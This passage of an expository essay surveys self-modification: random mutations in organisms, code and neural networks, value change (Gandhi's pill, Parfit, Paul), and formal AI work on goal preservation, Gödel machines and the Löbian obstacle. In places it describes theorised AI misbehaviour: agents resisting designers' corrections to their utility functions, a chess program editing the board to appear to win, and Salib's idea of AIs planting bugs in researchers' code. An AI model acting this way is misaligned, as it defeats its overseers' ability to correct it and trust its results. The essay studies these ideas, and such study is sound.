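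How often random changes help also depends on what produces them. Li and colleagues describe an experiment that altered the DNA-copying machinery of the bacterium *E. coli* so that it made different kinds of error. Strains that made more of the errors already common in the species had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations available, apparently because they already had most of the beneficial mutations those errors could produce. Strains that made previously rare errors had more beneficial mutations available.

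### When the parts interact

If a mind's parts depend on one another, that interaction should make helpful changes rarer. O'Brien, Holland and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this prediction by simulation in *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks*. In one set of populations, two genes each added to the value of a trait. In the other, the trait came from a small network in which one gene switched on a second, whose product limited its own further production. Mutations changed how fast the cell made or removed this product. After the populations had adapted to one best value of the trait, the researchers changed that value and watched them adapt again.

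Just after the optimum moved, random mutations were about 9.5% less likely to help in the network populations than in the additive ones. The gap narrowed as populations approached the new optimum and disappeared after a few steps. Averaged over the whole process, the expected wait for a helpful mutation was 235 generations in a network population and 136 in an additive one. The network model also produced a second cluster of mutations with clearly harmful effects, which the additive model lacked.

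The network did worse largely because fitness depended on the ratio between production and removal. A mutation that changed one rate without the other usually upset the ratio, much as Yudkowsky feared for the regions of a brain. However, mutations multiplied the rates in the network model but added to the trait in the additive model, and O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from that choice. A network of two genes is also far simpler than a brain. The simulation shows that interaction can make helpful changes rarer, but not how much rarer they would be in a mind.

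### Random edits to software

Fisher's limit of one half for tiny changes requires that changes can be arbitrarily small, but a program's text cannot change by less than one character. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) notes that biologists had to rework Fisher's theory for strings of letters for a similar reason. Suppose a text of 1,000 letters, written in a four-letter alphabet, differs from the ideal text in 10 places, and someone replaces a random letter with a different random letter. They hit a wrong letter 1% of the time and then pick the right replacement one time in three. The edit therefore helps about 0.33% of the time and does harm 99% of the time.

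Real programs tolerate random changes much better, because many different texts do the same job. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, then ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral, meaning the edited program still passed. Even for the least robust program, 21.2% were neutral. The edits only deleted or reused existing code, so they probably avoided many of the errors that random typing would cause.

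Schulte and colleagues found only a weak relation between the number of neutral edits and how much of the program the tests covered, so poor tests alone are unlikely to explain the neutral edits. Many edits changed how a program worked without making it wrong. For example, a sorting routine that divides a list in two and sorts each half can sort either half first.

A neutral edit can still have effects that the tests do not check. Schulte and colleagues give two correct ways to find the smallest of three numbers. One compares the numbers, and the other sorts the list and returns the first item. Both meet the stated requirement, but the second also reorders the list, which would break any other part of the program that relied on the original order.

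Unnoticed effects can also be good. In a separate experiment, the team planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the tests that would have revealed the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug. The main experiment measured only whether a program still passed its tests, so it shows how often random edits break a program but could not count improvements like these.

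### Random changes to neural networks

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern language models, uses millions or billions of numbers called weights, which can change by tiny amounts. In this respect it is more like Fisher's organism than ordinary code is.

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers made 352 random edits to a small language model, each on a fresh copy, and scored every edited copy on 128 school mathematics problems. An edit might, for instance, set a block of weights to zero or multiply it by some number. The unedited model's score varies by a few points between runs, so they counted an edit as having an effect only if the score fell outside the middle 90% of that variation. By this standard, 250 edits had no detectable effect, 78 made the model worse and 24 made it better. The largest edits, which changed tens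 of thousands of weights or more, did the most damage.

Luck could explain many of the 24 apparent improvements. If none of the 352 edits had any effect, about 18 would still have landed above the range by chance, and another 18 below it. But some improvements were real. Ling and colleagues retested the best eight edits on further problems, and the winner, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, raised the model's score on the final test from about 12% to 22.3%. A model with such a low initial score has a lot of room to improve, and a strong model would probably see fewer such gains.

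Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes to large models help surprisingly often. They added random noise to the weights of trained language models, and many of the resulting variants did substantially better at a particular task. However, the changes that most improved one task made the model worse at others, so whether a change helps depends on which tasks the model's owner cares about.

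*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) questions why the noise helped. Its experiments changed no weights and instead added a fixed random bias to the scores from which a model picks its next word. This matched the gains from weight noise and sometimes exceeded them. Small changes in how a model tends to answer may be enough to explain the improvement, although the paper does not rule out that useful variants lie near a trained model's weights.

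Gan and Isola also found that good solutions are extremely rare near the starting weights of an untrained network. This doesn't contradict Fisher's model, in which improvements should be easy to find when a system is far from its optimum, because Fisher counted any improvement, however slight, whereas Gan and Isola looked for variants that were already good at a task. A small random change may well improve an untrained network a little, but it will hardly ever produce a competent one.

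The effect of a change depends on where it is made as well as how large it is. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) disturbed 1% of the neurons in several language models. In one model, disturbing a random 1% lowered the score on a grammar test from 84.4 to 84.1, while disturbing a particular 1% lowered it to 55.2. A random edit will usually miss parts this important, so the average effect of random changes can make a system look safer to alter than it is.

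### From random changes to self-modification

Most random changes to the dengue virus and the small language model had no detectable effect, and more than a third of the random edits to software also had none. It is therefore more accurate to say that most changes with a detectable effect do harm than that most arbitrary changes do. Harmful changes made up 96–99% of those with a detectable effect in the virus, about 97% in the enzyme, and about three-quarters in the language model, or more after allowing for chance.

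An agent that modifies itself, however, need not choose at random, and in Fisher's model a little knowledge can greatly raise the chance that a change helps. With 100 traits, a distance of 1 and a step of 0.4, a change helps when *u* exceeds 0.2, which happens 2.3% of the time if the direction is random. If the agent knows enough to raise the average *u* from 0 to 0.2, the chance rises to about one half, even though the agent is still aiming about 78 degrees away from the optimum. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what would improve it could do worse than one that chose at random. If the average *u* is −0.1, for example, the chance falls to about 0.13%.

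An agent can also choose a change without understanding it. The small model that Ling and colleagues studied could edit its own weights, but on the school problems its best result was about as good as a random search's under the same rules. According to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), smaller models given this kind of task add random noise and guess, while a larger one takes measurements first. If an agent cannot predict what its edits will do, the figures for random changes are a reasonable first estimate for its edits.

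Selection can make up for not knowing which changes will help, as it did for the virus. If each change has a 2.3% chance of helping, an agent that tries 100 of them on separate copies has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that helps. It must then identify one that helps and discard the rest. A person who takes a hundred untested drugs in succession does not get this benefit, because each drug acts on a body already altered by the earlier ones.

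The virus experiment measured only how well a virus copied itself, which is a poor measure of human welfare, as Bostrom and Sandberg recognised in their category of "value discordance". In Fisher's terms, the best point for a person's welfare differs from the best point for their fitness. Because evolution did not select for welfare, a person is probably further from the best point for welfare, so a random change of a given size is more likely to improve their welfare than their fitness. With 100 traits and a step of 0.1, the chance of improvement is 2.3% at a distance of 0.25 from the best point and 31% at a distance of 1. For any goal, the chance stays below one half if the direction of the change is random.

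Random changes also help real organisms more often when they are further from the optimum, though the effect is smaller than this example might suggest. *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution* (2022) reports that typically about 1% of mutations across a bacterium's genome are beneficial. In the gene for one enzyme that handled an antibiotic badly, 3.4% of single-letter changes increased the bacterium's resistance. Illness or a new environment may likewise leave a mind with more to gain from change, but a random change would still probably not help.

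These results don't give a percentage for human minds, because nobody knows what numbers to put into the formula for a brain. A drug or an operation is also a very different kind of change from altering one letter of DNA, which is the smallest substitution a genome can undergo. Most deliberate changes to a brain are probably large by comparison. If so, under the model, an uninformed change is less likely to help than the figures for single mutations suggest.

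In all these experiments, the change did not affect how its results were judged. Mutations in the virus did not alter the sequencing machine, and random edits to the language model did not alter the correct answers to the mathematics problems. A change to an agent's values is different because it alters the standard by which the agent judges results. In Fisher's terms, it moves the optimum instead of the agent.

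## Judging a change of values by the old values or the new

Changes of values are the hardest self-modifications to test because the changed agent, like Suber's machine that turned violent, may approve of them. Even an outside observer may be unable to judge them. If a drug makes someone stop caring about their friends, an observer can measure the change, for instance by counting phone calls. But the count can't establish whether the change was bad, because the person would have thought so before taking the drug and may disagree afterwards.

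One answer is to judge the change beforehand, using the old values. Several writers on AI have argued that an agent that does this will almost always refuse the change.

### The pill that Gandhi refuses

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He reasoned that changing one's own goals is an action like any other, except that it affects everything the agent does from then on. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it used to want. An agent that can foresee such a change has a strong reason to prevent it.

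In Yudkowsky's version, which has become the standard one, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. According to *Preference stability*, a page on LessWrong, Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he thinks more murders would be bad. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed, so it keeps the goal.

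Gandhi has reason to refuse the pill if he cares about deaths and foresees that his future self would cause some. He doesn't need to value his pacifism for its own sake. His future self's delight in killing gives him no reason to take the pill, because he is judging it by the deaths it would cause and not by his own satisfaction. Someone who cared only about being satisfied, and who expected to enjoy murder and get away with it, might well take the pill.

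Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent's utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The most realistic exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose an agent faces a 50% chance of an attack in which it would lose 100 units. If it comes to value revenge and lets others see this, the chance might fall to 5%. Even if it loses a further 20 units each time it takes revenge, its expected loss drops from 50 to 6. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on cases like this, where an AI has to deal with other agents and may gain by changing its utility function.

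The agent that adopts revenge as a value makes that choice by its old values, which favour the deterrent. But if the deterrent fails, the agent will carry out a costly act of revenge that it would have condemned by its old values.

People also accept some changes in what they care about without any such bargain. The essay *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* points out that people with pollen allergies have to care about pollen, yet they gladly take a drug that lets them stop, because they never wanted to care about it. Similarly, a man who learns that an injury has dulled his concern for other people may want a pill that restores it. The argument for refusal therefore applies only to values that the agent, on reflection, wants to keep.

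### A hundred small pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) divides the change into small steps. In its example, Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

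Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would be willing to go down to 95%, but no further. But the decision about the sixth pill is made by a Gandhi at 95%, who minds violence a little less and thinks 90% would be tolerable. If every Gandhi accepts a successor who is up to five percentage points worse than himself, Gandhi falls to 90%, then 85%, and so on. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder.

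This result depends on each Gandhi using himself as the standard. Suppose instead that all of them agree on how much harm a Gandhi would do after *n* pills and differ only in how much they mind it. Let the original Gandhi consider that harm as bad as losing *Kn*² million dollars, where *K* is a constant. A Gandhi who has already taken *n* pills minds the same harm only (100 − *n*)% as much. The next pill adds *K*(2*n* + 1) to the harm, so he takes it if

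(1 − *n*/100) × *K*(2*n* + 1) < 1.

With *K* = 0.1, the original Gandhi would choose five pills. After he takes them, the left-hand side is 0.95 × 1.1, or about 1.05. His values have shifted too little to change the decision, so the changed Gandhi also refuses a sixth.

With *K* = 0.015, the original Gandhi would like to stop at 33 pills, which he values at about $17 million after subtracting the harm. But the left-hand side never rises above 0.76, so no later Gandhi refuses a pill, and they take all hundred. The original values that outcome at minus $50 million. In this model, small changes of value keep accumulating when concern for the harm fades faster than the harm grows. If the original Gandhi foresees that each successor will consider only the next pill, he should refuse even the first, unless he can commit himself to stopping.

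Alexander proposes such a commitment, in which Gandhi swears to take only five pills, or gives his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an arbitrary point because it stands out. The Gandhi at 95% will want to move the fence to 90%, so it works only if somebody else enforces it or if he would lose something he still values by breaking it.

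This kind of slide can also happen without a pill. Alexander describes sitting down to a computer game in the evening and planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more to him than ten minutes of sleep, and they still do every ten minutes after that until sunrise. Here time changes his preferences, and the remedy is again to choose a stopping point in advance and treat it as the only one available.

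### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for the conditions under which it fails. At each step, their agent acts in the world, for example by making a chess move, and also chooses its own next version. In one form of the model, it chooses its next policy. In the other, it chooses its next utility function and then follows the policy that is best according to that function. The agent can remain unchanged by choosing the policy or utility function it already has.

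At each step the agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility. It discounts later units, so that a unit *k* steps ahead is worth γ^*k* now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in how they work out the value of the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
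- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if it would go on following its present policy whatever it did to itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score to everything. To put numbers on this, suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the program wins half its games. After the change it would play carelessly and win one game in ten. Counting from the next game, the three agents value their options as follows:

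| Agent | Staying the same | Making the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, no policy can beat switching to a utility function that scores everything at 1. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifications, so it may adopt a terrible policy or wreck its own circuits by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that do equally well by its original utility function. Adopting a policy that would do worse in some situation the agent might reach would lower the expected utility of its present action, so an optimal agent never does it. Its next version is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each version after that.

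The hedonistic and ignorant agents harm themselves only when judged by their original utility functions, the measure Everitt and colleagues use. The hedonistic chess program performs perfectly by its new function. It might also resist anyone who tried to restore the old function, and it might pursue nothing except its own survival so that it keeps receiving its score.

The realistic agent is safer, but it will keep its first utility function even when that function is wrong, and it will resist designers who try to correct it. If its designers meant it to learn better values over time by updating the function, it will have an incentive to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out some kinds of cheating. A realistic chess program will not edit its own goal, but it might edit the program that runs the chessboard so that it always appears to win.

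Hibbard (2012) had proved a related result four years earlier in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses its next policy along with each action, and he showed that it would never switch to a different one. He assumed that the agent's discount rate stays constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and that it changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. His proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to make a better choice than the agent's current one at some later point. But the current policy already picks the best available choice at every point.

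Hibbard's rule requires a modification to be a strict improvement. An ignorant agent considers every modification a tie, so under this rule it would never modify itself either, even though it doesn't know what a modification would do. Everitt and colleagues let agents break ties in any way, so their theorem singles out the agents that are safe because they foresee the effects of a modification.

Both results assume that the agent knows the consequences of changing itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption next. Suber expected the tools for making such changes to arrive before that knowledge.

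### Agents that make small mistakes

A realistic agent also has to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it only comes close. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility compared with the best choices available. An agent of this kind that cannot modify itself loses at most ε however long it runs. If it can modify itself, then by step *t* it may be losing as much as

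ε/γ^(*t* − 1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

The formula follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* is worth only γ^(*t* − 1)δ when valued from the first step. The agent can make mistakes worth up to ε, so it may accept any plan for which γ^(*t* − 1)δ is no more than ε. Dividing by γ^(*t* − 1) gives the bound.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum possible utility is 10. If ε = 0.01, a thousandth of that maximum, the possible loss grows to about 0.03 after 10 steps, 0.1 after 22 and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, so the agent may be getting no utility. The agent can therefore adopt a policy that becomes worthless after 66 steps, even though it calculated at the start that the error was tiny. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and an error that is again a thousandth of the maximum, the possible loss takes about 690 steps to reach the maximum.

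Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in the example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If its predictions are off by at most one percentage point, the loss is at most about 1.65. Both limits hold at any time, and self-modification does not raise them, because the agent never makes a change that looks harmful given its nearly correct information. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too steeply.

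These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. It assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human can correct it. The result matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. A disaster 66 steps away is a small loss if γ describes what everyone concerned really wants, but it is still a disaster if programmers added discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

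Knowing about its own imperfection would not be enough for an agent to guard against this, because, as Tětek and colleagues note, its reasoning about the imperfection would contain errors of the same size. The reassuring theorem therefore holds only if the agent has foresight and the right standard, and applies them almost without error to the far future.

### The young Russian

People's values change even without deliberate intervention. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential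 to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who remains as someone else.

In middle age he does change his mind and asks her to revoke the document. Normally, someone who has been promised something can release the other person from the promise. Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel that she had made this promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband could not release her from it on his behalf.

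The document is a Schelling fence, and the wife plays the role of Gandhi's friend. It protects the young man's values against greed and comfort, but equally against anything he might learn. If he had later discovered that the gift would leave the peasants in debt to a worse landlord, even his younger self would have wanted to stop it. The wife could do better by asking which reasons for changing course the young man would have accepted, and keeping her promise unless one of them applies. Patients who write advance directives face a similar choice about how firmly to bind their later selves.

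### Choosing to become someone else

Parfit's Russian knows what he values now and what he fears becoming. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices that people must make without that knowledge. Some experiences teach a person what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Some also change what the person cares about most. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative. Her main example is having a first child.

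Under standard decision theory, people should estimate how good each outcome would be for them and choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul argued that people cannot do this for a transformative choice if they judge outcomes by what they would be like to live through. Before the experience, they don't know what it is like, so they cannot say how much they would value it. They also cannot tell whether to use their current preferences or the ones they would acquire. In another of her examples, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand why. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because becoming vampires may have caused it.

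Paul's critics replied that people can form reasonable expectations without knowing what an experience is like. Parents' reports and surveys of their wellbeing give some idea of how a first child tends to affect people. Richard Pettigrew, who works on decision theory, proposed treating one's own future values as another uncertain fact. Someone might think it 70% likely that they would come to value parenthood highly, and use that probability to calculate an expected value as usual. This accounts for uncertainty about future values but doesn't resolve the conflict between present and future preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argued that a person should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves, but this leaves open how much weight each should get.

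Paul accepts that such evidence exists, but objects that someone who makes an intimate choice by consulting averages and ignoring their own point of view is choosing inauthentically. She suggests that people should choose partly on whether they want to discover what they would become. This may suit parenthood, but it is poor advice about the vampire's bite or Gandhi's pill, because a person can discover that they have become dreadful.

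A broader reply is that ordinary growth changes values all the time, and people are usually glad of it. Children who care mostly about sweets become adults who care about their work and their neighbours, and hardly any of them want to go back. Children who protected their values as strictly as the realistic agent does would never change in this way. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people deliberately take part in such changes. A student who signs up for a class in classical music may not enjoy the music yet, but she suspects that it has something to enjoy. She has a faint grasp of the value she hopes to acquire and corrects it as she learns.

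She changes as gradually as Gandhi declines, so small steps alone don't make a change of values safe or dangerous. But she wants to reach the end, even if she sees it only dimly, while Gandhi at the start would be appalled by where he ends up. So before taking any step, it is worth asking whether one would accept the likely final result.

### When later approval is evidence

Approval after a change is evidence that the change was good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose someone thinks a change is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of people approve after a good change and 30% after a bad one, approval triples the odds that the change was good, raising the probability from 50% to 75%. If the change itself produces approval, so that 90% approve in either case, the probability stays at 50%. The murder pill itself makes Gandhi content, so his contentment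 is not evidence that taking it was good. The same may be true of the vampires' enthusiasm.

Judging whether a change of values was good requires a standard that doesn't come only from the new values. People often have such a standard because some of their values stay the same. They may care about health, keeping promises or not hurting others both before and after the change, even if they rank these things differently. If they keep no relevant values, their later approval cannot settle whether the change was good.

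Later approval of a change deserves more trust if it came from learning something that the person could also have checked before the change. A man who gives up a prejudice after working alongside the people he despised can say what he found out about them. A pill that erased the prejudice might leave him with equally good values, but his approval would give less reason to think so. Approval also deserves more trust if some people regret the same change, since that shows the change does not produce approval automatically. The most trustworthy verdict comes from someone on whom the effect has worn off, which is possible only if the change is not permanent. A person who praises a drug while taking it, and still praises it a month after stopping, has judged it with something close to the old values and a memory of the new ones.

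A person can reasonably approve of the result of a choice without that approval justifying the choice. In a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discussed Parfit's case of a teenage girl who decides to have a baby now instead of waiting until she can give a child a better start. Years later she loves her son and is glad that he exists. Her gladness is reasonable, but it does not show that she was right not to wait, because it comes from her attachment to this particular boy, and she would have become just as attached to a child born later.

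Disapproval before a change can be tested the same way. A realistic agent refuses any real change in its goals, good or bad. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him a murderer, and by the same reasoning a committed murderer would refuse one that would make him a pacifist. Their refusals show only that the old and new values conflict. To judge a change of values, an observer has to consider the reasons for the agent's verdicts before and after the change, not just the verdicts themselves, and the effects on everyone else.

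### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Many accounts of danger from AI assume that a capable system would make itself more capable, because that would help with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib used the argument about the pill against this assumption. He argued that an AI, like people, has reason to fear a more capable successor, because the successor might not share its goals.

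An AI that tries to avoid this by passing on its exact goal may fail, as Salib explains. Suppose training rewards a system whenever it produces a paperclip. The system may come to value bending metal into the right shape, because that is what it was doing when it was rewarded. If it trains a more capable version with the same rewards, the new version may find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The new version is better by the programmers' measure, but to the first system it is a powerful rival that wastes metal. Editing itself instead of building a separate successor would not help if the edits left the system with different goals.

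AIs sometimes learn goals that differ from what they were rewarded for. Salib cites an experiment in which programmers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always fewer keys than chests. When the programmers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. Salib adds that even a perfect copy of an AI could compete with the original if the copy's goal were to make paperclips itself, rather than have the original make them.

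Salib expects an AI to become able to recognize this danger first, then to improve itself, and only later to make sure that a successor shares its goals, which researchers call alignment. His reasons are that recognizing the danger takes only part of the knowledge that self-improvement takes, and that alignment seems harder than either. If so, AI systems at about human level would stop improving themselves until they had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at that level, at least if the systems have some influence over whether they are improved.

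The strength of their reason would depend on the odds. Suppose a successor would achieve ten times as much as the present system if it shared the system's goals, and nothing if it did not. Building the successor would then achieve more on average whenever the chance of shared goals was above 10%, although a system that could solve alignment first would do better to wait. The argument also requires a system with lasting goals of its own. A system that cares only about finishing its present task has no reason to care about its successor's goals. The argument also doesn't rule out people making AI more capable themselves, as Salib acknowledges. He thinks AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, for instance by putting bugs into researchers' code. A plateau would therefore be evidence for his view, but rapid progress directed by people would not refute it.

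Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works with him on the dangers of AI, think AI systems that can improve themselves probably will. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they respond to the hope that a clever enough AI would correct any bad values it started with. They argue that an AI will correct what it regards as flaws, judging by the values it already has. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably become more dangerous, not kinder. They compare drug addiction to a spiral of self-modifications, in which a step leaves people less willing or able to turn back.

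People sometimes become kinder as they reflect, but Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to impulses those people already had. Someone torn between spite and a wish for peace may choose peace, but an AI torn between two strange drives would have to rely on other strange drives to choose between them. Reflection could even remove a good trait. An AI that began with something like human curiosity might delete it after deciding that calculating the value of information would be more efficient.

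The argument is sound for a system with no concern for people, since such a system has no reason to acquire any. It is weaker for a system whose values are partly good. An AI that cared about people but tended to flatter them could recognize the flattery as harmful and want to be rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems will by default lack the human motives that make such corrections possible, while more hopeful researchers think that training can instil some of them. The two sides therefore disagree about which values an AI would start with, though both can accept that it would use those values to decide what to repair.

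## Testing a change before adopting it: proofs and statistical tests

An agent that judges changes by its present values still has to find out what each change will do. If it plans many changes, it needs a very reliable way of finding out, because small risks compound. Suppose each change has a 99.9% chance of being harmless and the risks are independent. The chance that 1,000 changes are all harmless is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the agent would have to cut the risk of each change to about 1 in 100,000. For a billion changes, the risk of each would have to be about 1 in 100 billion.

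In these figures, every failure counts as permanent. An agent that notices and repairs its failures can tolerate far more risk, since a thousand changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, would require about one repair on average. Compounding matters most for failures that the agent cannot notice or reverse.

Showing that a risk is small takes many trials. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a risk below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and a risk below 1 in 100 billion takes about 300 billion. A proof could give the same assurance without any trials.

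### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied what formal systems can prove about themselves. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the program's own code, its hardware, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. When the program proves that a rewrite would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone, it makes the rewrite.

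"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to search for proofs, as Wu, Yin and colleagues explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025). A rewrite that improves on the current code can still be a mistake if it blocks a better one that the search would soon have found. The machine therefore has to prove that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search.

The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but it judges every rewrite by its present utility function. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues studied also judges changes this way, but it relies on perfect foresight rather than proof.

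Such proofs are rarely available. According to Wu and colleagues, the main obstacle is that someone must supply a correct model of the environment, and the machine must then prove something about how a complex learning system will behave in it. Uncertainty about the world is less of a problem, because the machine can reason about probabilities. Nobody knows how to prove, for example, that a new training method will make a neural network better at conversation. Gödel's work also implies that some useful rewrites will have no proof. A machine that finds no proofs keeps its original code, which is safe only if that code was safe to begin with. Recent programs that edit their own code rely on benchmark scores instead, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) note in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

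### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that uses proofs has a further problem approving a successor that will also use them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have studied this problem since 2013 under the name "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. The main question, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, is how the original agent can trust that all the later ones will keep similar goals.

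Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a program to check every step. The agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It cannot work out each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that the agent would not. It would therefore like to argue in general terms:

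1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code. It has to prove line 2 inside T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does. Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe", T can also prove that the action is safe. So T can prove that its own proof of an action's safety would be reliable only if it can already prove the action safe directly.

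Löb's argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T can prove L, then this action is safe." The argument also assumes T can prove that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.

- Imagine that T can prove L. T can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof that the action is safe.
- T accepts its own proofs about this action, so the action is safe.
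- It follows that if T can prove L, the action is safe. But this is exactly the sentence L, so T has now proved L.
- By the first step, T can therefore prove that the action is safe.

The same argument applies to any action. If T could prove, for every action, that a proof of safety in T means the action is safe, then it could prove that every action is safe, including setting off a bomb, and its proofs would be worthless. A trustworthy system therefore cannot prove that it is trustworthy in general, and an agent that reasons in T cannot approve a successor merely because the successor also reasons in T.

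The agent could avoid this problem by using a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It could then trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the last, and the extra axioms would run out after a fixed number of generations.

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They extended their model to agents that do not fully know their environment, as long as chance plays no part in it. Their extension to probabilities was crude, and they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to itself to accept. This is a large gap, because any real-world agent faces uncertainty. LessWrong lists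 a later attempt at the probabilistic case, which its author labelled preliminary.

### Proof or trial

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs because they thought statistical testing was unsuitable for changes that could fail catastrophically. A program's average score on a set of problems might be an adequate test of a change to its speed, but not of a change to the code that represents or interprets its goals.

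A graduate student who worked on machine learning and had some experience checking programs objected on LessWrong that some statistical methods give guarantees almost as strong as a proof, such as a chance of failure below 1 in 10^100. This does not always take a huge number of trials, although another reader thought it would. A standard test for whether a number is prime picks random numbers and does a calculation with each. Mathematicians have proved that a number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 167 rounds is below 1 in 10^100. No similar theorem guarantees that a harmful change to a mind will show up in a fixed share of tests.

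The student also argued that an AI could choose changes that are easy to prove things about. For example, it might divide all possible situations into a limited number of groups and check every move from one group to another. A researcher working with MIRI replied that such checks suit a program whose design the checker understands. An AI that starts a chain of a million successors cannot inspect the last one, because a far more capable AI will have designed it on unfamiliar principles. The first AI needs a general argument that safe builders only build safe builders, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such an argument.

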